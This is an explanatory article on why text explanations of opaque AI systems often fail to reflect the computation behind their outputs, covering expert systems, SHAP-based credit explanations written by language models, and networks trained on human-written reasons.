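# Why it is hard to generate faithful text explanations of opaque AI systems

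## What it means for a text explanation to be faithful

A text explanation of an AI system is an ordinary-language account of why the system gave a particular output, or of what its internal state contains. Programmers have built software that prints such accounts since the 1970s, and the field is now called explainable AI. A patient, a loan applicant or a judge may want an explanation to help them accept or contest a decision, and an engineer may want one to help find a fault. It is now easy to generate fluent text, but much harder to ensure that it is true of the computation behind the output, partly because of the kind of system that now needs explaining.

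### Opaque models and activations

A model is opaque if nobody can read its computation directly as reasons. Most opaque models are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplication and addition. The multipliers, called weights or parameters, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer.

A toy network is enough to show the trouble. It takes in two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes three intermediate values:

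$$u = \max(0,\ 0.5a - b), \qquad v = \max(0,\ 2b - a), \qquad w = \max(0,\ 0.2a + 0.4b)$$

The network's output is $2u + 3v - 0.7w$, and the answer is yes if the output is above zero. For $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the intermediate values $u$, $v$ and $w$ are 0.5, 0 and 1, so the output is 0.3 and the answer is yes. Those three values are an activation, which is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer (one stage of the chain) and one position (one place in the input, such as a word) while it processes that input.

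The network answers yes when $a$ is far enough from twice $b$, relative to the size of the two numbers. This is a better explanation than saying that $b$ counts against a yes and happened to be small. That explanation fits when raising $b$ to 1.5 lowers the output to −0.84, but it fails when raising $b$ to 2 gives 2.02, a firmer yes than the original. Finding the better explanation took algebra on the network's nine weights. Nobody does that algebra by hand for ResNet, a popular image classifier. *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), reports that ResNet has about 50 million learned parameters and uses about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image.

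### When the program could print its own rules

Expert systems, the first programs for which researchers built explanation facilities, did not have this problem, because their programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. The standard example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how its explanations worked. Under MYCIN's Rule 009, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The programmers built every rule from 60 basic functions, each of which had an English template with blanks. Filling in the blanks turned a rule's code into a readable sentence. During a consultation, the program also recorded each goal it pursued, the rules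 it tried for that goal, and why any rule failed.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. The program looked up its current goal and the rule that tied the question to that goal. It then printed the three conditions of the rule that were already established, the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow if that one held. The user could type HOW to ask how MYCIN had established any of these conditions. For the organism's oxygen needs, it printed the rule it had used, and for the gram stain, it printed "You said so" with the number of the question the user had answered.

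Text that a program generates from its own code is faithful by construction. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, explained that such text stays consistent with the code, whereas ready-made sentences that a programmer stores beside the code can stop matching it. This guarantee was limited in MYCIN, whose explanation facility could read the rules but not the interpreter that decided which rule to try next. Programmers wrote their own knowledge of the interpreter into the explanation routines, so that part of the text was only as accurate as their knowledge. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, described MYCIN's answers as accurate for a portion of its reasoning. A user who wanted the overall scheme had to ask for every rule.

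A larger problem was explaining why the rules were right. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. Doctors follow this rule because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens permanent teeth. MYCIN's rules contained nothing about bones or teeth because the program could give the correct advice without that information, so printing the rules could not provide the reason.

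Swartout found the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program for dosing a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. One asked why the program had temporarily cut the dose. The program's trace consisted of steps such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and it did not include the medical reason for the cut. The programmer had used that reason when writing the code, but the code could run without it.

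Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system in which a second program wrote the advisor. This automatic programmer started from a goal (administer digitalis), a model of causes and effects in the heart, and general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to a patient whose condition makes the drug more dangerous. It recorded every step by which it turned the goal into code. When a user asked the finished advisor why it needed the patient's potassium level, the advisor could print that low potassium and digitalis can each lead to the same dangerous heart rhythm, so it lowers the dose when potassium is low.

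Someone who asks why a program did something may want to know what the program did or what makes that the right thing to do. Faithfulness concerns what the program did. MYCIN could print the rules it had used, but it mostly could not justify them. A neural network comes with neither kind of explanation, because it has no rules to print and no programmer chose its weights for a reason.

### Faithful, plausible, complete

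*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, a distinction that later work often uses. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces human readers. It can be either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

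Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging how good it looks. As Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, anyone who could do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warned against inferring faithfulness from how well people work with the explanations, and gave a hypothetical example. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and will do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with which words the model used.

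What to measure instead is less clear, since nobody has an agreed definition of the "reasoning process" of a few billion multiplications. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions beneath the tests then in use:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

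Each assumption justifies a test. Under the last one, for instance, a tester can delete the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. But each assumption is also doubtful. The last one fails for the toy network, because the effect of $b$ on the output depends on $a$.

A more recent proposal requires only that an explanation have predictive value. In the test proposed in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts what the model will answer to a slightly changed question (a counterfactual). If the explanation is faithful, the observer should predict better with it. This test is practical and fits what most people want an explanation for, but it measures only behavior. If two models behave alike on all the nearby questions, the same explanation will pass for both, even if they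 work differently inside. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, treats all such tests as proxies, because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and notes that their results can vary across tasks and models. Calling an explanation faithful therefore tells readers little unless they know which test it passed.

An explanation is complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered to the output. A program can check this when the computation is explicit. *Why Not?* (2026) sets such a standard for software that plans missions with an optimization solver. An explanation of why a plan could not include some item must cite only real constraints of the problem, each constraint must be necessary, and together they must prove that the item does not fit. A neural network has no such list of constraints to check an explanation against.

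Researchers disagree about whether completeness is part of faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) require a faithful explanation to disclose all the relevant causes, though it need not map one-to-one onto the internal computation. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) separate the two concepts because a text can omit one influence and still be right about the others. The choice determines whether an explanation that is accurate but omits a cause counts as unfaithful or only as incomplete. Using separate terms seems better, since allowing a longer explanation can fix an omission but not a false statement.

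### What the text describes and what writes it

Gilpin and colleagues separated explanations of a network's processing, which describe why an input led to an output, from explanations of its representations, which describe what information the network holds. They compared the first kind to a program's execution trace and the second to its data structures. A text explanation may also describe a mechanism, meaning how one internal state causes the next.

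The toy network illustrates each kind of claim for $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. The reason for the output is that 3 is far enough from twice 1. The content of the activation (0.5, 0, 1) includes the fact that $a$ is more than twice $b$. Part of the mechanism is that $u$ rises above zero when $a$ exceeds twice $b$ and then pushes the output up. Each claim needs different evidence. Testing the reason means changing the inputs. Testing the mechanism requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal state. For example, setting $u$ to 0 by hand drops the output to −0.7, a no. Testing a claim about content means checking whether the information can be recovered from the activation. But 0.5, 0 and 1 are enough to work out that $a$ was 3 and $b$ was 1, so the activation also contains the fact that $a$ is odd. Nothing later in the network uses that fact, so a true description of an internal state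 may have no bearing on why the model answered as it did.

The text can come from a template, a separate trained generator, or the model being explained. MYCIN filled its templates from a trace of the rules it had used, so the text reported rules that had produced its output. *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models* (Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt, 2020) reviews newer systems that fill templates from feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature raised or lowered the output. Templates are easy to control but stiff to read. However, a method such as LIME gets its scores by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behavior around a single input. These scores may be wrong, so a template can report them accurately and still misdescribe the opaque model.

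A separate generator is a second network that learns to write explanations from examples. Mariotti and colleagues cite one that learned from images of tissue paired with pathologists' reports. This approach produces more natural prose, but it needs a lot of data and the text is occasionally incoherent.

Language models made the remaining option possible, which is to have the system explain itself. One can ask a model to explain an answer it has just given (a self-explanation) or to write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought). *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that self-explanations reflect genuine introspection. It adds that asking a model for an explanation may change the decision being explained.

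### Why training rarely rewards the truth

A trained explanation generator, whether a separate network or the model being explained, learns to produce text that scores well on its training signal. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the model's output, $h$ the computation that produced $y$ from $x$, and $t$ the text. The score is usually a function $S(x, y, t)$ that does not take $h$ as an input. For example, it may measure how closely the text matches reasons that a person wrote, or how highly a person rates it.

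Two models can give the same output for every input even if one looks answers up in a memorized table and the other calculates them. The same text maximizes $S$ for both, so unless it is too vague to distinguish a lookup from a calculation, it is false of at least one of them. It may be true of the other if the reasons people write happen to match what that model does, but training did not produce the match. Jacovi and Goldberg also concluded that plausibility dominates in generators that learn from written explanations, and that nothing guarantees faithfulness. More annotation does not help, because annotators do not know $h$ and so cannot supply the right label. Human ratings can make the problem worse. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that, because people favor simple descriptions, developers who rely on human judgments may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

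A few methods include part of the computation in the score. Natural language autoencoders, for example, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. But even a generator with full access to $h$ would have to leave most of it out, because nobody could read a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network. Such an explanation always exists, as Gilpin and colleagues observe, and consists of every parameter and every operation in the network.

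Ordinary prose also follows a single line of reasoning, while Barez and colleagues cite evidence that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, compute along many paths at once. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model might recall the answer, recognize the 8 times table and compute the division in parallel, but a written explanation would present only one of these as the method. They acknowledge that the evidence comes mostly from smaller models, but they expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones.

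Jacovi and Goldberg argued that any readable explanation loses information, so a critic can always find inputs on which it departs from the model. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and over which range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. In the toy network with $a = 3$, the claim that raising $b$ counts against a yes is correct while $b$ is below 1.5 and wrong beyond that. A reader who knew this range could safely use the claim, but its wording doesn't indicate the range.

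## A credit decision turned from feature scores into a paragraph

Researchers who checked text explanations of credit decisions against the feature scores behind them found many errors, even though this looks like one of the easier cases. Another program has already reduced the opaque model's computation to one number per input feature, so the text generator only has to put the numbers into words. Anyone who has the numbers can check the text against them, but the numbers also have problems.

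The numbers usually come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the most widely used method of feature attribution. SHAP starts from the model's average output over a reference group, such as all past applicants. It then fills in one applicant's features one at a time and records how much each changes the output. That amount can depend on which features came before, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. These averages are the scores, and they add up to this applicant's output minus the average output.

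Suppose that a loan model gives applicants an average approval probability of 0.60. One applicant has an income of €31,000, three missed payments, an oldest account of 14 months and €4,000 in savings. The scores are −0.05 for income, −0.20 for missed payments, −0.08 for account age and +0.03 for savings, so the model's output is

$$0.60 - 0.05 - 0.20 - 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.30$$

and the lender refuses the loan.

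### Which facts, in what order, in which words

Older text generators worked in stages. *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions* (Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei) lists these as content determination, text planning, sentence planning and surface realization. Content determination means choosing the facts, such as whether to include all four scores or only the three that counted against the applicant, and whether to mention the average of 0.60. Text planning puts the facts in order, perhaps by size, with missed payments first. Sentence planning decides which facts share a sentence and how to link them, so income and account age might be joined with "and", while savings need a "but". Surface realization picks the words. The scores help little with this last stage, since a score of −0.08 doesn't determine whether to say account age mattered "slightly" or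 "a lot".

With a template, a programmer makes all these decisions in advance:

> The model estimated a 30% chance of approval, compared with an average of 60%. Three missed payments lowered the estimate by 20 percentage points, an account age of 14 months lowered it by 8, and an income of €31,000 lowered it by 5. Savings of €4,000 raised it by 3.

Like MYCIN's templates, this one cannot misreport the data that fills it. It is also dull, and the applicant has to guess why the age of an account should matter. A language model can do better on both counts, but it usually makes all the decisions in one go. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) notes that current systems do little to separate the choice of evidence from the framing, the wording and the checking. Given the same table, a language model might write:

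> We were unable to approve your loan, mainly because you missed three payments, which suggests that you have had difficulty managing your debts. Your income of €31,000 also weighed heavily against you, and your oldest account has been open for only four months. With just €4,000 in savings, you would have little to fall back on if you lost your job.

This paragraph reads well but contains three kinds of error. It gives the account's age as four months instead of 14 (a value error). It puts income before account age and describes income as having "weighed heavily", although income has the smaller score (a rank error). It presents savings as a weakness, although they raised the probability (a sign error). *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) measures accuracy as the share of stated ranks, signs and values that match the table. The paragraph gets 75% for sign, 75%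 for value and 50% for rank. The rank score is lower because swapping two features puts both in the wrong place.

Two further claims, that missed payments suggest difficulty managing debts and that the applicant would have little to fall back on, are not in the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues class such statements as assumptions and exclude them from their accuracy figures, since the scores can neither confirm nor refute them. The first assumption may well be true of borrowers, but the scores only show that missed payments lowered this model's output, and the second gives a sensible reason for an effect that did not occur.

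### Reiter's four challenges

Before language models could do this kind of writing well, Ehud Reiter described its difficulties in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* (2019). He used as his model a passage from an oil company's report on whether water or gas lay close to a well. The passage was written for engineers and geologists who had to help decide whether to drill. It linked the evidence into an argument, referred to "minor amounts" of water, and marked some conclusions as unlikely or merely possible. Reiter saw four challenges for software that was to do the same: evaluation, vague language, narrative, and communicating data quality.

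Language models have helped most with narrative. Reiter's example was a calculator that gave a smoker called John a 6% chance of lung cancer within six years. The most accurate explanation would list John's age, race, schooling, smoking and family history, followed by the result. Reiter expected people to understand a narrative better, such as "John has smoked a pack a day for 50 years, so he may develop lung cancer even though nobody in his family has had it." Language models write such sentences easily, and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites studies in which lay readers preferred them to the raw scores. But Reiter also pointed out that they are less accurate, because the calculator just combines numbers and the writer adds the reasoning implied by "so" and "even though".

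Progress on vague language is more mixed. Reiter wanted software to use everyday terms such as "minor amount" without misleading anyone. Language models use such terms fluently but don't reliably tie them to the numbers. In a football example from *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), ball possession "slightly" improved a team's chances of an award, and shots on goal gave a "minor" boost. A reader cannot tell from these words which mattered more. Rewording also has limits when the features are unfamiliar. Reiter and his colleagues once showed an ecology professor explanations from a program that classified leaves, and he struggled with them because the program used different features from the ones he looked at.

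Reiter asked whether people's ratings of an explanation reliably predict whether it would help them catch the system's mistakes, and whether someone should check its accuracy first. Language models have made accuracy easy to check, because one model can extract the claims from another's text for a program to compare with the table. It is still unclear whether the text helps anyone. Asking a language model for an overall grade is less informative than checking each claim. In *Explingo* (2024), which used one language model to write explanations and another to grade them, the grader gave every text from a basic prompt 4 out of 4 for accuracy, so its grades could not rank those texts by accuracy.

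The least progress has been on data quality. Reiter imagined using a cancer model trained on Americans for a woman from Delhi who had been malnourished for most of her life, or for an adopted man who did not know his family history. In both cases, the explanation should warn that the prediction may be less accurate. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the language model copied the probability correctly in nearly all of the texts. But a table of SHAP scores does not show how well the training data fits the applicant, so a generator that works from the table has no basis for a warning.

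### How often the text departs from the scores

One way to get a text generator is to train a small language model on examples. Burton and colleagues built a dataset for this, called TEXEN. They trained ten types of model on 40 datasets and computed feature scores with SHAP and three other methods. Eight computer scientists looked at charts of the scores and wrote 700 summaries. Only 469 passed a manual check, so even the experts' texts failed a third of the time. (Burton and colleagues give the total as 496 pairs in their introduction, but their training, validation and test sets add up to 469.)

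They replaced the feature names with placeholders such as F4, so the generator had to use the scores and could not guess from the names. Then they trained two existing language models, BART and T5, on 328 of the pairs, and checked the output of eight versions of BART by hand on 30 test cases. Depending on the version, 25% to 42% of the sentences contained an error or made no sense. The rate was only 6% to 15% for sentences about the predicted class, but 49% to 91% for sentences about unnamed groups, such as "all the remaining features", which require the generator to keep track of what it has already mentioned.

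Automatic metrics did not reveal the problem. Every trained generator scored between 0.14 and 0.18 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the human-written texts. A fixed template scored 0.05, although it only restated the feature scores and could not get them wrong. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) reports that tautological text, which explains nothing, can match or beat real explanations on standard metrics.

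Larger language models need only instructions and the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had four models from 2024 explain 60 predictions about football awards, German loans and students' exam results, giving them the four largest SHAP scores for each prediction. GPT-4o then extracted the claims from each explanation. The models got at least 96% of the signs and 82% to 98% of the ranks right. The researchers' own explanations were about as accurate, with 97% of the signs and 94% to 97% of the ranks right.

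Those figures depend on what is in the table. In a second experiment, the researchers reversed every sign before passing the table on, so that scoring goals appeared to lower a team's chances of the award. If the language models had made only their usual number of errors, about 4% of the signs in their texts would have matched the original table, but 15% to 31% did. The models had often restored the sensible direction. In the student data, they did this most often for the number of classes a student had failed. Some of their accuracy on ordinary tables may therefore come from common sense rather than from reading the scores.

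Models trained on real data produce counterintuitive scores even when nobody has reversed them. Van den Bulck and colleagues took 400 predictions that would lead to a refused loan, a denied promotion, remedial classes or rejection by a law school, and had five language models explain each one from its three largest SHAP scores. The share of signs the models reported correctly ranged from 71.2% for GPT-4o mini to 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 86% of the sign errors, the model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. In the German loan data, having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history counted in an applicant's favor. GPT-4o mini never described these features correctly, while the two best models were right 80% to 94% of the time.

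Some tables contained no reason for the bad outcome. The researchers assigned remedial classes to any student with a predicted risk of failing above 10%, so for a third of these students all three scores pointed toward passing. Two of the language models then generated false explanations, which told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

The errors also affected some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases because it associated longer experience with commitment. The share of women in that range was twice the share of men. As a result, the model got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding protected attributes such as gender from the language model does not remove this disparity,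 because the errors come from other features.

Careful prompting is not enough to prevent such errors, at least in small models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a test in which a model with 2.7 billion parameters was given the four main factors in a loan decision, with their signs. In one case the researchers audited, the model reversed three of the four signs. Common sense would not have reliably given the right signs, because income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants in their data and lowered it for the rest.

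Checking the text afterward works better. He and Martens started with the 100 texts from the worst of four runs, to leave room for improvement. About 30 contained an error. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 extract the claims from each text, used a program to compare them with the table, and sent any errors back to the language model for rewriting. After two rounds of checking, only three texts had errors. But when they added another agent to improve the flow of the prose, 25 to 28 texts had errors at the end. That agent had suggested moving related features together, which changed their rank, or reversing an influence to fit common sense.

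### How the scores can change while the model stays the same

All these studies compare the text with the scores. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that their results extend to the model only if the SHAP table is faithful. A text explanation of this kind can be unfaithful because the text misstates the scores or because the scores misrepresent the model.

The second link depends partly on the reference group. Suppose each feature in the loan model has a fixed effect per unit. Its score is then this effect multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The table compares the applicant with all applicants, whose average approval probability is 0.60, and then with approved applicants only, whose average is 0.81.

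| Feature | Applicant | Effect on probability | Average, all | Score | Average, approved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | −0.08 each | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| Account age | 14 months | +0.002 per month | 54 months | −0.08 | 74 months | −0.12 |
| Income | €31,000 | +0.01 per €1,000 | €36,000 | −0.05 | €45,000 | −0.14 |
| Savings | €4,000 | +0.02 per €1,000 | €2,500 | +0.03 | €5,500 | −0.03 |

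Both sets of scores lead to the same output of 0.30. But in the second set, income ranks above account age, and savings count against the applicant. Two of the three statements in the fluent paragraph that were wrong under the first set are therefore correct under the second, although the model and the applicant are the same. The first set explains why this applicant did worse than the average applicant, and the second explains why they did worse than people who got a loan. A text that leaves out the comparison group is ambiguous even if it matches its table.

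Correlated features cause a different problem. To compute scores, SHAP needs the model's output when some features are still unknown, so it fills in values for them. Suppose the lender also records late fees, which rise exactly in step with missed payments, and the model does not use them. One version of SHAP fills in unknown features with values from randomly chosen applicants. Late fees then score 0 and missed payments keep their −0.20. Another version uses values from applicants who share the features already known. Late fees then reveal the number of missed payments, so whichever of the two comes first moves the output by −0.20 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each scores −0.10. The applicant would read that late fees were one of the two biggest reasons for the refusal, although the model never used them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit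 Models* (2026), on the reasons lenders give for refusals, cites separate work on dependent features and on the choice of reference group.

Changing the attribution method can also change the scores. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME on their loan model. Eight of the ten most important features were the same under both methods, but their rankings were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.43, not statistically significant).

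*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established tests of feature scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so testing does not always settle which explanation is better. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the features an explanation names and checks whether the output stays about the same. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes those features and checks whether the output falls.

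Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favor different explanations. Suppose a model's refusal score is 0.8 for anyone with a past default or a bankruptcy, plus 0.2 for a short credit history. An applicant with a default, a bankruptcy and a short history gets a score of 1.0. One explanation names the default, and another names the short history. The first is more sufficient, because keeping only the default preserves 0.8 of the score, while keeping only the short history preserves 0.2. The second is more comprehensive, because deleting the short history lowers the score to 0.8, while deleting the default changes nothing when the bankruptcy is still there.

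Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" leaves such choices open and that whoever picks a test has to justify it from the setting. They tried this on one US bank's proposed procedure for choosing which reasons to give in its refusal notices. The setting was enough to justify some of the procedure's choices but not to settle others.

### Legal duties to give reasons

The law concerns the decision itself, not a table of scores. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to state its specific, principal reasons in an adverse action notice. They also require those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The Consumer Financial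 Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this existing requirement to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), which dealt with lenders that pick reasons from a sample checklist even when none of them fits. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but does not have to disclose its algorithm, according to CDBF's summary of the judgment, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*. If the company invokes trade secrets, a court or authority must weigh them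 against the person's interests.

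## Networks trained on reasons written by people

The credit explanations started from a table of scores, so a program could check the text against the table. In the 2010s, researchers also began to train networks to write reasons directly, using sentences written by people as examples. These reasons were fluent and specific, but nothing in the training tied them to how the classifier had reached its answer.

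### A bird classifier with captions

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built an early system of this kind for photographs of birds. Their dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species, each with five sentences written by people to describe the bird. A classifier identified the species with 84% accuracy, and a second network, the generator, wrote a sentence about the photograph one word at a time. The generator received 8,192 numbers from the classifier's second-to-last layer and a code for the predicted species. The species code could resolve ambiguities in the photograph, such as whether a bird had a red eye or a red eyebrow.

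Training minimized a loss, which is a number that gets lower as the output gets better:

$$-\log p(w \mid I, C) \;-\; \lambda\, p(C \mid \tilde w)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $C$ is the species, $w$ is a sentence that a person wrote about the image, $\tilde w$ is a sentence sampled from the generator, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The term with $w$ rewards the generator for making the person's words likely. The term with $\tilde w$ rewards sentences that let another network identify the species without seeing the image. A caption about a large bird with a white neck and a black back could describe a western grebe or a Laysan albatross. A caption that also mentions the grebe's red eye distinguishes the two, so it gets a higher reward.

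Neither part of the reward depends on how the classifier recognized the bird. If it recognized western grebes by the water around them, a sentence about the red eye would still earn the full reward, because people mention the eye and it identifies the species. The generator read numbers from inside the classifier, but training rewarded it only for using them to describe birds.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspection, which explains how a model arrives at its output ("filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits the output ("it has red eyes"). They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who don't know how vision systems work. The people who wrote the training sentences had only been describing birds, but the program printed the predicted species, the word "because", and the generated sentence. This format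 hid the distinction, since a reader would take the sentence as the reason for the classification.

Much of the text was based on the species rather than the photograph. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the system wrote for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, but a version that knew only the species was close behind at 2.92, although it wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a colorful bird, the sentence included colors that the swallow did not have.

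For the follow-up paper *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) asked people to check the system's sentences for 2,000 photographs. About 52% of the original system's sentences got every feature right. Adding a network that checked whether each feature appeared in the photograph raised this to about 60%. Such a check can catch a mention of a red beak that isn't in the photograph, but if the beak is there, it can't show whether the classifier used it.

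*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already raised this concern about a game-playing program. A separate model, trained to reproduce what human players had said about their strategies, generated the program's explanations. These explanations might not describe the program's decisions faithfully, even if they sounded plausible.

### Half a million explained answers

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected human reasons on a much larger scale. In its task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). An existing dataset, SNLI, had about 570,000 such sentence pairs with the correct labels. Camburu and colleagues paid crowd workers to explain the labels. Each worker saw a pair and its label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and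 wrote a reason. For example, the premise that a man leans over a pickup truck entails the hypothesis that he is touching a truck, and the reason is that leaning over it implies touching it.

Crowd workers give reasons why a label is correct, which may not be why a model predicts it. Some words in SNLI hint at the label. "Nobody" and "sleeping", for instance, appear mostly in the hypotheses of contradictions. Earlier researchers had found that a network could predict 67% of the labels correctly from the hypothesis alone. No crowd worker would explain a contradiction by saying that the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping", but a model might well rely on that word.

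The main model turned each sentence into 4,096 numbers and combined the two lists. A classifier used the result to choose a label, and a decoder used the same result, together with a label, to write an explanation. With $x$ for the pair of sentences, $y^*$ for the correct label and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ for the words of the human explanation, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log p(y^* \mid x) \;-\; (1-\alpha) \sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1},\, y^*,\, x)$$

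The weight $\alpha$ balanced the label against the explanation. Camburu and colleagues set it to 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on held-out data.

This loss does not measure the classifier's internal computation. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing the guitar" and the hypothesis is "He is sleeping". The classifier could output "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping", while the decoder generates the explanation that nobody can play the guitar and sleep at the same time. The loss would be just as low as if the classifier had compared the two activities. A model could even get every label right by one method, reproduce every human explanation by another, and reach the lowest possible loss.

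The explanation part of the loss didn't include the model's own answer. During training, the decoder received the correct label regardless of what the classifier predicted, so it learned to generate a justification for whatever label it was given. It received the classifier's predictions only after training.

Adding explanations barely changed accuracy, which was 83.96% with them and 84.01% without. Camburu and colleagues saw this as a good result, because the network could justify its answers with almost no loss of accuracy. They then checked the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. Where the label was right, about 35% of the explanations were correct, meaning they gave a good argument for the label.

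The e-SNLI paper also argued that explanations are harder to fake than labels. A network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but wrote only about 7 correct explanations. This shows that the decoder needs the premise to write a good explanation, but not that the classifier uses the premise, because the two can rely on different parts of the input.

Another of their results suggests that a model can predict the right label without giving a correct explanation. When they ran the trained model on MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied kinds of text, it got 57% of the labels right, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. But in the sample they checked, only about 2% of the explanations for correct labels were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic. Although the decoder may simply have struggled with unfamiliar text, the classifier was often right when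 the decoder could not give a sensible reason.

Camburu and colleagues made the label depend on the explanation by training one network to write an explanation and a second to predict the label from that text alone. Accuracy fell to about 82%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64% in the better version. However, the first network still learned by imitating people, so its text doesn't reveal why it produced that reason. The second network may also have relied on the explanation's phrasing rather than its content. Crowd workers often explained neutral pairs with "just because … doesn't mean …", so that phrase alone would be enough to predict the label.

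### Searching for contradictions

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, tested this two-network design by searching for inputs on which it would contradict its own explanations. The search had four steps:

1. Train a reverse model that takes a premise and an explanation and produces a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. Take an explanation from the system under test and write statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its key terms into a sentence pattern typical of another label.
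3. Give each contradictory statement to the reverse model, with the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
4. Run the system on the new hypothesis and check whether its explanation is one of the contradictory statements.

In one case, the premise was that a guy in a red jacket was snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he was outside in the snow, the system answered "entailment" and explained that snowboarding is done outside. The search produced the simpler hypothesis that he was outside. The system now answered "contradiction" and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

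Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions, of which 540 were distinct. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic, so they estimated about 443 distinct, realistic contradictions. They had found none by reading through explanations themselves, so an ordinary user would rarely have noticed the problem.

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but it does not reveal the true reasons or, as Camburu and colleagues pointed out, prove that an explanation was unfaithful. Suppose a system is given a photo of a dog and answers yes to "Is there an animal?" because there is a dog, but no to "Can you see a husky?" because there is no dog. It may have detected the dog when processing the first question and missed it when processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in the decision.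 The snowboarding case may be similar. The system predicted its label from the explanation alone, so the false statement about snowboarding probably did cause the wrong label.

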